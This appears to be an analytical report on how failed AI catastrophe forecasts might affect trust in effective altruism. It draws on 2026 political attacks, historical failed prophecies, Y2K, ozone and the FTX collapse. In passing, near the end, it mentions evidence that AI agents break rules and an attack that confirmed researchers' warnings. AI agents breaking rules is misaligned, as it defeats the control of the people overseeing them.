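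Even a clear result would apply only partly to failed warnings. When donors learn that a charity's staff stole money, they learn about the staff's honesty, and they may reasonably wonder about people who worked closely with them. A wrong forecast is evidence about judgement instead. The FTX collapse damaged the whole movement, but it involved fraud, so it is weak evidence of what an honest mistake would do.

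If people reason carefully, distrust should spread most to work that depends on the same kind of judgement. Someone who decides that effective altruists exaggerate rare disasters has good reason to doubt their claims about engineered pandemics, which also involve small probabilities and little direct evidence. She has much less reason to doubt a trial's count of malaria cases. Work on animals falls in between, because the suffering of caged hens doesn't depend on a forecast, but estimates of how much they suffer are uncertain. However, people may not reason carefully, and might avoid anything with the movement's name on it.

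### How the warnings became linked to effective altruism

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Standard, the post drew more than 100 million views. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the hostile activist DataRepublican writes that right-wing influencers then suspected an organised campaign and traced the funding of nonprofits such as METR, and that the name effective altruism kept coming up.

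Newspapers took the connection to a wider audience, and their coverage shows that a person can disown the movement and still be counted as part of it. In September the New York Post ran a story linking supporters of a slowdown, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to the movement. Amodei says he isn't part of it. The Standard reported his denial in October, but added that his sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Amodei's former roommate.

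The Trump administration attacked effective altruism and the warnings about AI together. The Defense Department adopted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the philosophy "defective altruism". AFP reports that a White House memo alleged that effective altruists would rather save shrimp than families. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

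This has had practical consequences for AI safety groups. According to a Washington Post story summarised in World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, Trump's allies want large consulting firms, rather than nonprofits, to check AI companies' systems. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced it would set up an external evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture, though the timing doesn't prove that Sacks was the reason.

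### Hostility before any prediction has failed

These attacks didn't depend on a failed prediction. The administration objects to slowing down American AI while China catches up, and it would presumably object even if the warnings were certain to be right. The attacks are evidence that opponents can link the movement's causes, but they don't show how people who once believed the warnings would react if the predicted date passed uneventfully.

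DataRepublican's argument begins with Coxon's post and soon turns to shrimp farming and research on how much weight to give different species. DataRepublican distrusts both the AI warnings and the animal work, though no AI forecast has failed.

There has been similar confusion over weather warnings in New Zealand. In 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington evacuated before a large swell that did limited damage, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, distinguish ordinary warning fatigue from distrust of institutions. Before a cyclone in April, for example, one mayor refused to declare an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Better forecasts might persuade residents who are tired of warnings to heed them again, but they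 probably wouldn't change that mayor's mind.

Trump has come closest to using a failed forecast. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he claimed that people who warn about AI had earlier said climate change would extinguish the world, and that "now they're on to the next one". Effective altruists didn't make the climate prediction he describes, and climate scientists don't generally claim the world should have ended by now. Still, the post shows how an opponent could use a failed AI forecast against pandemic work, much as critics of environmentalism bring up the biologist Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine.

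Hostility to the movement doesn't follow party lines exactly. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attacks it from the left, mainly for giving very rich people a moral excuse to seek wealth and power. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were unhappy when Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order for longer government reviews of AI models. Bessent worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks, so an official can evidently take the danger seriously without sympathizing with the movement.

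To separate the two kinds of distrust, researchers could survey people now about how much they trust the movement on AI, pandemics and global health, then survey the same people after a well-known deadline passes. If only opponents of the warnings trust the movement less, politics is the likelier explanation. If people who had believed the warnings also lose trust in the movement's global health work, the failed prediction is probably the cause.

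### Would probabilities protect the movement?

One reply is that most serious warnings give a probability or a condition, so an uneventful decade wouldn't refute them. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that when nothing happens, people should ask whether 5% was a sensible estimate and whether it justified precautions.

Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or to be raising an alarm about nothing. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster and none occurs, the listener should lower the probability that the forecaster is reliable only from 50% to 47% (0.45/0.95). If the forecast had been 90%, that probability should fall to 9%. Low forecasts protect a forecaster's credibility less when there are many warnings. After ten independent 10% warnings and no disasters, the probability that the forecaster is reliable falls to 26%.

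Some experimental evidence supports including probabilities in warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people trusted warnings with probabilities more than standard warnings, which only mark the area at risk.

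People often leave out the probability when they repeat someone else's warning. Coxon wrote that AI developers believed AI "could" kill everyone. Trump's version was that people say AI is going to destroy the world. A careful forecaster can defend her original words, but many people will have seen only her opponents' version.

Conditional warnings have a similar weakness. If researchers warn of disaster unless companies slow down, and the companies do slow down, the warning hasn't failed when no disaster follows. Critics can still call it a false alarm, as some did with the Y2K bug.

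### Would anyone connect the warnings with other causes?

Someone who has never heard of effective altruism can't hold a failed AI forecast against it. AFP describes the movement as once little known outside the technology world and some academic and political circles. Recent publicity has weakened the protection that obscurity gave it, but the number of views on Coxon's post is a poor measure of how much. The same person may be counted several times, and someone could read the whole post without learning about the movement. Surveys can also overstate awareness, because "effective altruism" is two ordinary words that people may think they recognise. A good survey would ask respondents to explain the term before asking whether they liked it.

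Public ignorance of where the warnings came from is most useful to charities that depend on many small donors. It does little to protect charities from the reactions of officials, journalists and large funders, who are more likely to know. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations matters more than the opinions of the many people who have never heard of either organisation. But well-informed funders can also tell a speculative forecast from a health programme with measured results, so they may be less likely to hold the forecast's failure against the programme.

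The attention hasn't visibly shrunk the movement. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at its October conference in New York. He has an interest in saying so, and conference guests are a poor sample of the public.

Measured results probably give global health charities better protection from the damage of failed AI warnings. Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, answers the administration partly by pointing to the more than $2.6 billion that donors have given to charities GiveWell recommends. Some critics already distinguish the movement's charitable work from the rest of it. The Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times called the movement dangerous but praised its charitable roots, and The New Republic conceded that some of its members fund worthy projects.

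But this defence doesn't help every cause equally. The Economist cited concern for shrimp as a sign that the movement had become strange, and the White House memo used shrimp as an insult. Good results from malaria nets may help a malaria charity keep its donors but do nothing for a campaign on shrimp farming or for research on future pandemics.

### Would a correct warning raise trust?

The Economist called effective altruists' record of predicting rapid AI progress impressive, and noted that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their old blog posts. If effective altruists had ignored AI to protect their reputation, they would not have received this credit, and people might have blamed them for staying silent if something went wrong.

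In the earlier example, the listener thought there was a 5% chance that the forecaster was reliable and the disaster would happen, which would make her certain that the forecaster was reliable. There was a 95% chance of no disaster, which would lower her confidence in the forecaster to 47%. Her average confidence across the two outcomes is still 50%. An honest warning therefore doesn't reduce a fair-minded listener's trust on average, though the most likely result is a small loss.

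However, the community could be right about AI progress and still be wrong about catastrophe, and people may accept a warning while rejecting whoever gave it. World Journal reports that the administration adopted some of the safety advocates' recommendations even as it pushed the advocates aside. That could be good for AI policy but bad for the movement's other causes.

### Why a date makes a warning riskier

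When a warning includes a date, everyone can declare it wrong on the same day, which they can't do with a warning that AI might someday cause a catastrophe. If nothing terrible happens by the end of the decade, journalists can reprint Coxon's post and ask what went wrong.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, and another gives 50% by the end of the century, with roughly the same chance each year. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2030, a listener who initially gave each forecaster a 50% chance of being reliable should lower that to 33% for the first but only to about 49% for the second. The second estimate barely changes because that forecaster had predicted only about a 4% chance of catastrophe in those four years.

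When many people forecast dates, the earliest and most alarming forecast is likely to get the most attention, and if it is wrong, the public may blame the whole movement. People may also confuse a forecast of AGI in 2027 with a prediction of catastrophe in 2027, though AGI could arrive then without causing one.

Forecasters could avoid this by never giving dates, but then nobody could catch their mistakes, including the forecasters themselves.

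A missed date could do the most harm to AI safety itself. Suppose the public hears that disaster is likely by 2030 and stops listening when nothing happens, but dangerous AI arrives in 2040. Researchers would have been right about the danger but might have lost the trust they needed to get anyone to act. Simmons and Sutter similarly found extra deaths when tornadoes struck places that had had more false alarms.

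## What happened to earlier movements built on one predicted catastrophe

Other groups have rearranged their lives around a catastrophe that didn't come. Their histories are the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens to a community when its main assumption fails, although the groups believed very different things for very different reasons.

| Group | What members staked | What they expected | What happened | Afterwards |
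|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites | Property, crops, standing with neighbours | Christ's return on 22 October 1844 | No visible return | Many gave up; others founded new churches |
| Dorothy Martin's followers | Jobs, homes, reputations | A flood on 21 December 1954 | No flood | The group dissolved |
| Population movement | Careers, number of children | Hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s | Far fewer deaths | The main organisation changed its name and survives |
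| Peak oil believers | Jobs, homes | Collapse of industrial society within years | Oil production kept rising | The movement faded around 2011 |
| Y2K programmers | Mainly working time | Computer failures on 1 January 2000 | Few serious failures | They moved on to other work |

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State, took a biblical passage about 2,300 days to mean 2,300 years. He counted forward from a Persian decree of 457 BC and concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. When his supporters pressed him to be more precise, he named the twelve months up to 21 March 1844. That date passed, and so did a second one in April. Miller publicly confessed his error but still thought the day was near. In August another preacher, Samuel Snow, calculated a new date of 22 October.

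Many Millerites gave away or abandoned their property, and some let their crops go to ruin, according to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025). After the predicted date passed, children taunted them in the street. Somebody burned down a Millerite church in Ithaca, and a mob in Illinois attacked a congregation with clubs and knives.

Many Millerites gave up the belief and tried to rebuild their lives. Some returned to their old churches, a substantial number joined the Shakers, and others chose new dates in 1845. One group kept the original date, 22 October, but decided that it marked the start of a new stage of Christ's work in heaven, a claim nobody could check. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group and now has more than 20 million members, but its later success did not help farmers who had lost their harvests.

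The movement also drew people away from other causes. Joshua Himes, who became Miller's publicist and organiser, had led a Boston congregation known for its work against slavery and for women's rights. Adventist Peace Fellowship's *Joshua V. Himes* quotes the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who praised Himes's record but lamented that he had "become the victim of an absurd theory". In a passage reprinted by Spectrum (2007), Garrison also vouched for Miller's honesty and noted that the question would at least be settled by the end of the year.

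There is little evidence that Miller's failed prophecy discredited abolitionism. The two movements shared some members, and *Year of Jubilee Is Come*, a study of Black Millerites, argues that enslaved and free Black Americans turned to Miller's message because their country had denied them freedom. But abolitionists had their own organisations and arguments, which did not depend on Miller's predicted date. The clearest harm to abolitionism was that people like Himes spent time on Millerism instead.

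### Dorothy Martin and *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous study of a failed prediction, claims that the failure made believers more committed. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood on 21 December 1954 and expected flying saucers to rescue her followers the day before. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the psychologists, members who had barely tried to recruit anyone before began recruiting eagerly.

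In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used the researchers' newly unsealed notes to argue that this account is false. The group had been looking for recruits for months before the prediction failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine had printed his letter. The group dissolved soon after the failure. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which contains a defense of the prediction.

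The researchers also helped cause the behaviour they reported. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he told Laughead that his faith was wavering and asked for help. Laughead replied at length that he had given up nearly everything and could not "afford to doubt". Martin wrote her message about the reprieve only after Riecken came back into the house and said his doubts had gone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

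Laughead had lost his job at Michigan State University's health centre because he preached to students, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter after relatives questioned his sanity. Even other occultists kept their distance. A Detroit psychic who had warned people not to trust any particular date excluded one of the undercover observers from a séance because of her ties to the Laugheads.

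Kelly's criticism has limits. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. He also said that a flawed study weakens the theory of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) less than Kelly thinks. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. The evidence suggests they stopped promoting the prediction but kept believing in the aliens.

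Other groups don't support the original claim well either. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prediction either didn't increase recruitment or reduced it. An influential review concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but of its five examples of survival, two groups had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members. Surviving groups are easier to study because researchers can find and interview their members, while a group that broke up in a week may leave no trace.

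### *The Population Bomb*

In 1967 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted vast famines between 1970 and 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. The next year he and his wife Anne published *The Population Bomb*. Its prologue said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs", as quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

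Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions. Farmers grew much more food with new varieties of wheat and rice, and birth rates fell. According to a Genetic Literacy Project article that uses figures from Our World in Data, large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, although the world's population had more than doubled.

Supporters of the movement had risked less than the Millerites, but some of their choices were just as hard to reverse. Some Americans decided not to have children. The Ehrlichs had only one child, though they would have loved a second, according to Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*. Ehrlich's career didn't suffer. Stanford gave him a named chair in population studies in 1977, midway through the period of the predicted famines, and he stayed there for the rest of his working life.

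In 1968 Ehrlich, Richard Bowers and Charles Remington founded Zero Population Growth, which campaigned for smaller families in the United States. It later asked its members to help choose a new name and became Population Connection. It still wants to stabilise the world's population and has more than 30,000 members, though its influence on schools has shrunk. State and national policymakers backed population education in 1975, but by 2025 the organisation's programme was the only one of its kind left in the country, according to Population Connection (2025).

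Environmentalism survived by shifting its focus away from population control. According to EBSCO, every major environmental organisation emphasised population control around 1970. Most later gave it much less attention and concentrated on pollution, wildlife and eventually the climate. They could do this because those problems were real whether or not the predicted famines came. Effective altruists who work on malaria or factory farming are in a similar position, since a failed AI forecast wouldn't make their work less useful.

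The population movement did its worst harm to people who had never joined it. Dorling says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. India sterilised an estimated 6 million men in one year in the 1970s, after the government had suspended civil liberties and police could round up men for surgery. *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, traces this programme to a chapter in which Ehrlich suggested sterilising Indian men with three or more children. That puts too much blame on one book, because India had run a national family planning programme since the early 1950s. Dorling also credits the book with helping to widen access to contraception and abortion.

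According to SourceWatch's *Population Connection*, Remington recalled that Zero Population Growth's founders limited the group to the United States because they didn't want North Americans telling other countries what to do. But they couldn't control how officials elsewhere used the claim that disaster was certain.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on whether they would cost more in ten years. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally put $200 on each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. By September 1990 the $1,000 basket had lost $576 of its value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

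Ehrlich might easily have won the bet, though many people took his loss as proof that his whole outlook was wrong. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested the same basket over all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looked at the five metals separately and found a roughly even split between the two men. It still concluded in Simon's favor on the larger question, because prices had barely changed since 1900 even though the world was producing 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel.

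Ehrlich could win most of the bets without any long-run rise in prices. Suppose one metal doubles in price over a decade while another halves, and they swap places in the next decade, so neither has a long-run trend. A $400 basket with $200 of each metal is worth $500 after the first decade, because the first metal is now worth $400 and the second $100, and Ehrlich wins. If the bet starts again with $200 of each, he wins the next decade too. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

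The bet was also a strange test of Ehrlich's main forecast, which was about food. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet on different trends, and Simon refused. *Care to Wager Again?* finds that most of the directly measurable trends moved in the direction Ehrlich and Schneider had bet on over the first ten years.

A bet on when AI will pass some test could mislead people in the same way. It would be a good check on whether someone can forecast that test, but it might provide little evidence about whether AI is hard to control. Anyone who wants to use a result as evidence for or against the larger claim should first estimate how likely that result would be if the claim were false.

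### Peak oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production in most of the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970. His followers applied similar reasoning to the whole world, and in the 2000s, as oil prices rose, some concluded that the global peak was imminent and that industrial society would collapse after it.

*National Decline as the End of the World* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2013) estimates that more than 200,000 Americans adopted the peak oil movement's view between 2005 and 2010. Some changed jobs or moved to places where they could grow their own food, while others did much less. Writing from inside the community, Hemenway (2010) argued in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that plenty of its commentary was sober analysis, though many members had an apocalyptic streak.

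The price of oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008 and then collapsed with the world economy. Meanwhile, drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and American production more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. There was no single day when all believers in peak oil had to admit they were wrong. According to a review on the website Resilience, Schneider-Mayerson's book dates the end of the movement to 2011, so it seems to have faded as fewer people found it convincing.

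Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the people who moved house or left careers. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed readers of two blogs, by the writer James Howard Kunstler and by Kathy McMahon ("Peak Shrink"), so the sample probably had a higher share of committed believers than the wider group of people who worried about oil. The consequences must also have varied a lot. Someone who left a good profession may have found it difficult to return, while someone who insulated her house and learned to grow vegetables still had lower bills and homegrown food.

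Peak oil is in some ways the closest match for AI safety. Its supporters included geologists and engineers, and they had production data and an early forecast that had come true. They were right that the oil in a given field runs out, but they moved too easily from that claim to a much larger one about society. According to an article by Schneider-Mayerson, disaster films encouraged them to imagine change as sudden and explosive instead of gradual.

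### Y2K

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 1900 and 2000 were both stored as 00. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States.

Very little went visibly wrong because of the Y2K bug. There were some failures, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But aircraft kept flying and the power stayed on. People have since argued about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

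Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing for Y2K late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, but also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin has used comparisons like this to argue that a lot of the spending was unnecessary. These comparisons are good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because if failing to prepare had meant disaster, at least one of those countries should have had one.

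The countries that started late are weaker evidence that nobody needed to do anything. They could install software that American companies had already repaired, copy those companies' methods and concentrate on the most important systems. Some also depended less on old computers, or could fix a fault after it appeared. The comparison therefore shows roughly what the last part of the spending achieved once others had done much of the work, not what would have happened if every country had waited.

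Engineers had better evidence than the outcome, because they could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch what happened. When a billing program failed the test, they knew that program needed repair, even if they couldn't say how much damage the failure would have caused.

The people who did the repairs had risked little of their careers on the warning. Their work depended on it for a few years, since their contracts would end around the deadline whatever happened, and employers could use their skills on other projects if the warning was wrong. A community worried about correlated error would like its members to have careers like this.

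### Warnings that came true

Most of these cases are well known because they make good stories about failure, so they can't show how often serious warnings fail. Suppose scientists give 100 serious warnings and half are right. If people retell 20 of the false warnings and only 5 of the true ones, anyone who learns from famous cases will think 80% of warnings fail. Some true warnings are also easy to forget because people acted on them and prevented the harm.

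People acted on the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, worse than anyone had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol and began to phase the gases out. Ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

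Unlike with Y2K, scientists could measure the damage before the repair took effect and then watch it slow down, so few people today dispute that the treaty was necessary. The treaty came two years after Ehrlich's famine window ended. His failed forecast evidently hadn't stopped governments from listening to other environmental scientists, at least when they had good measurements.

People don't always act on a true warning. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its booster seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died.

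A fairer comparison would take all the prominent warnings from one year and check later which came true. A list from 1975 would include Ehrlich on famine, Molina and Rowland on ozone, and the geochemist Wallace Broecker, who warned that year of pronounced global warming. Ehrlich was wrong and the other three were right. This list is far too short to give a success rate, but it leaves a very different impression from a list of famous failures.

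Selection can also make the harm to members look smaller than it was. Someone who reads about the Millerites will learn much more about the Seventh-day Adventists than about the people who lost their farms.

### How the AI safety community compares

AI forecasters usually give probabilities, whereas Snow named a day and Ehrlich said that nothing could prevent the famines. AI forecasters have also moved their dates both earlier and later, which suggests that they are responding to evidence. Miller changed his dates only after they had failed, so they always moved later. But if there was never any danger from AI, a researcher who put the risk at 50% has lost as many years of their career as one who was certain.

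The evidence for AI risk is also better than the evidence in most of these cases. Researchers can test AI models, much as engineers tested computers for the Y2K bug by setting their clocks forward, and the Hugging Face attack confirmed some of the researchers' warnings. However, peak oil believers also had technical evidence, and it supported their claims about oil wells much better than their claims about the end of industrial society. Evidence that AI agents break rules likewise supports only part of the case for expecting a catastrophe.

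Many people outside effective altruism share the worry. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Martin's group lacked this kind of outside support, but the population movement had it, since scores of well-known scientists supported Ehrlich. Ehrlich and his allies underestimated how farmers and governments would respond, a subject on which biologists have no special expertise. Agreement among AI researchers is therefore most useful on what the systems can do. To judge how companies and governments will respond, the community also needs people who have studied how those institutions dealt with earlier dangers.

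The forecasts about food and oil failed partly because shortages raise prices, which makes solutions profitable. AI companies have a similar incentive to fix products that annoy their customers, but less incentive to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Ozone depletion also mostly harmed people other than those causing it, and it took a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

The strongest resemblances are social. People change careers because of a forecast, spend their time with others who have done the same, and rely on a few experts for the date. Once they have given up a lot, they may find it as hard to doubt as Laughead did. These resemblances don't make the forecast false, but they do mean that someone's willingness to sacrifice for a belief is poor evidence for it.

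The population movement also shows that work based on a false premise can do harm. The example of 1,000 people left this out by treating AI work as achieving nothing if the premise is false. If each person's work did 4 units of harm in that case, the expected value of working on AI would fall from 5 units to 3, and even a risk-neutral person would have no reason to prefer it to other work. Most safety research couldn't do nearly that much damage, but a law might if it delayed useful medicines for years or gave a few companies lasting control of AI.

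## What the FTX collapse showed about concentration

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists lost one of their largest donors in about ten days. Nothing had changed about malaria, pandemics or AI, but people who had made separate plans discovered that those plans all depended on one company. Of all the events in the movement's history, this one most resembles the kind of failure this report is about.

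### From earning to give to bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried set out to do good by earning to give, which means taking well-paid work to donate much of the money. He started at the trading firm Jane Street and then founded Alameda Research, which profited from differences in the price of Bitcoin between Japan and other countries. Later he founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrencies. He was fairly obscure in 2020, but in 2022 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

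FTX's charitable foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By September it had reported commitments of more than $160 million.

With that much money available, many people concluded that the movement now lacked talent rather than funds. The economist Tyler Cowen put this to Bankman-Fried in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried thought people exaggerated, since he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely well. He thought new projects often failed to start because the funder, the founder and the employees never committed at the same time, so somebody had to set a date, guarantee the money and get everyone to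 turn up. This is sensible advice for starting projects quickly, but following it makes everyone's plans depend on one person's guarantee.

Ten months later, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. It couldn't pay them, because Alameda had been using their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether the business that paid for them was legitimate. On 13 November, Karnofsky wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that fraud was very likely. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

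### The money, and the plans that relied on it

The Future Fund's staff were "devastated" that many grants they had committed to would probably go unpaid, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public total for those grants, but some individual cases are known. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Vox, 2022) disclosed that Vox's Future Perfect section had paused a reporting project because its $200,000 in funding came from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

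An organisation that had grown in expectation of the money was worse off than one that had never been offered any. Suppose a charity has a reliable income of $1 million a year, spends all of it and keeps $500,000 in reserve. A donor promises another $1 million a year, so the charity doubles its staff and spending. If the donor then disappears, the charity is spending $1 million a year more than it receives, and its reserve runs out in six months. If it had not grown, its reliable income would still cover its spending.

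Grantees risked losing not only the money they were still expecting but also grants they had already received and spent. When a company goes bankrupt after a fraud, the managers of its estate can try to recover money it gave away, because that money may have belonged to its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

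The shortage also affected groups that had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy, the movement's other very large funder, paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its standards. FTX's former grantees were now applying for the same money as these groups, which could lose grants as a result.

### What members thought afterwards

Members' trust in effective altruism's leaders fell further than their faith in its ideas. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered in December 2022. Of these, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations, compared with 25% about the movement's principles. The survey also found that 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

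People who cared more about longtermist causes, which the Future Fund had existed to support, were less concerned on every question and less likely to want big changes. Perhaps they already trusted the leaders more, or had looked into the matter more closely. But if the people closest to a mistake are usually the least troubled by it, a community can't rely on them to warn others. The most engaged members, however, were more worried than others about the organisations and their leaders, which offers some reassurance.

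Satisfaction with the community fell by a modest amount and then mostly recovered:

| When people answered | Who answered | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Annual survey | 7.26 |
| Late 2022, after the collapse | Later respondents to the annual survey | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 398 people in a follow-up | 6.77 |
| 2024 | Annual survey | 7.11 |

The figures for 2020 and late 2022 come from the 2022 *EA Survey*. The gap between them is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. In December 2022, people recalled a bigger fall of 0.54 points since the start of November, but they may have misremembered how happy they were before the scandal. The difference between 2020 and 2024 is small enough to be chance.

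The follow-up is harder to interpret. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers found in *Updates on community health survey results* that satisfaction was slightly lower than in late 2022, by 0.13 standard deviations. Yet the same respondents remembered being even less satisfied just after the collapse. They may have misremembered, or satisfaction may have reached its lowest point some time in 2023, after the details of the fraud came out. The follow-up also recruited some respondents through a forum post that mentioned a survey on harassment, and they were less satisfied than those recruited by email.

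Other effects lasted longer. A year after the collapse, trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than in the first weeks. Of the survey's respondents, 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. Almost a third had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Only 4% had stopped working on EA projects and 3% had stopped donating, but people who had left the movement were the least likely to respond.

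By then FTX was one of several complaints. Of the people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13% cited FTX as a very important reason, while 16% cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

### What the public thought

Most of the public seems not to have connected FTX with effective altruism, because most people had never heard of the movement. In a Rethink Priorities survey of 6,130 Americans, 19% claimed to have heard of it, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks on whether they had. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that about 16% claimed to know of it in a survey after the collapse, so the scandal doesn't appear to have made the movement famous. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 13 of 233 survey respondents who had come across the movement mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

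In one public survey, only nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine thought badly of the movement, and they made up more than half of all respondents with a negative view of it.

Institutions reacted more strongly than the public did. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* reports that the Future Fund had given a global health centre at Stanford University $1.5 million for work on preventing the next pandemic, and that Stanford took down the announcement of the grant. Other recipients cut their ties or kept their distance. Members also hid the connection by no longer using the movement's name. Moss thought the name might be tarnished, but that promoting each idea separately had a drawback too, since newcomers would no longer find one recognisable movement to join.

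### The double-or-nothing bet

In the same interview with Cowen, Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

Each round multiplies the expected amount of good by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so a risk-neutral player accepts. After n rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ, and the expected amount of good is 1.02ⁿ times the starting amount.

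| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if the player wins every round | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
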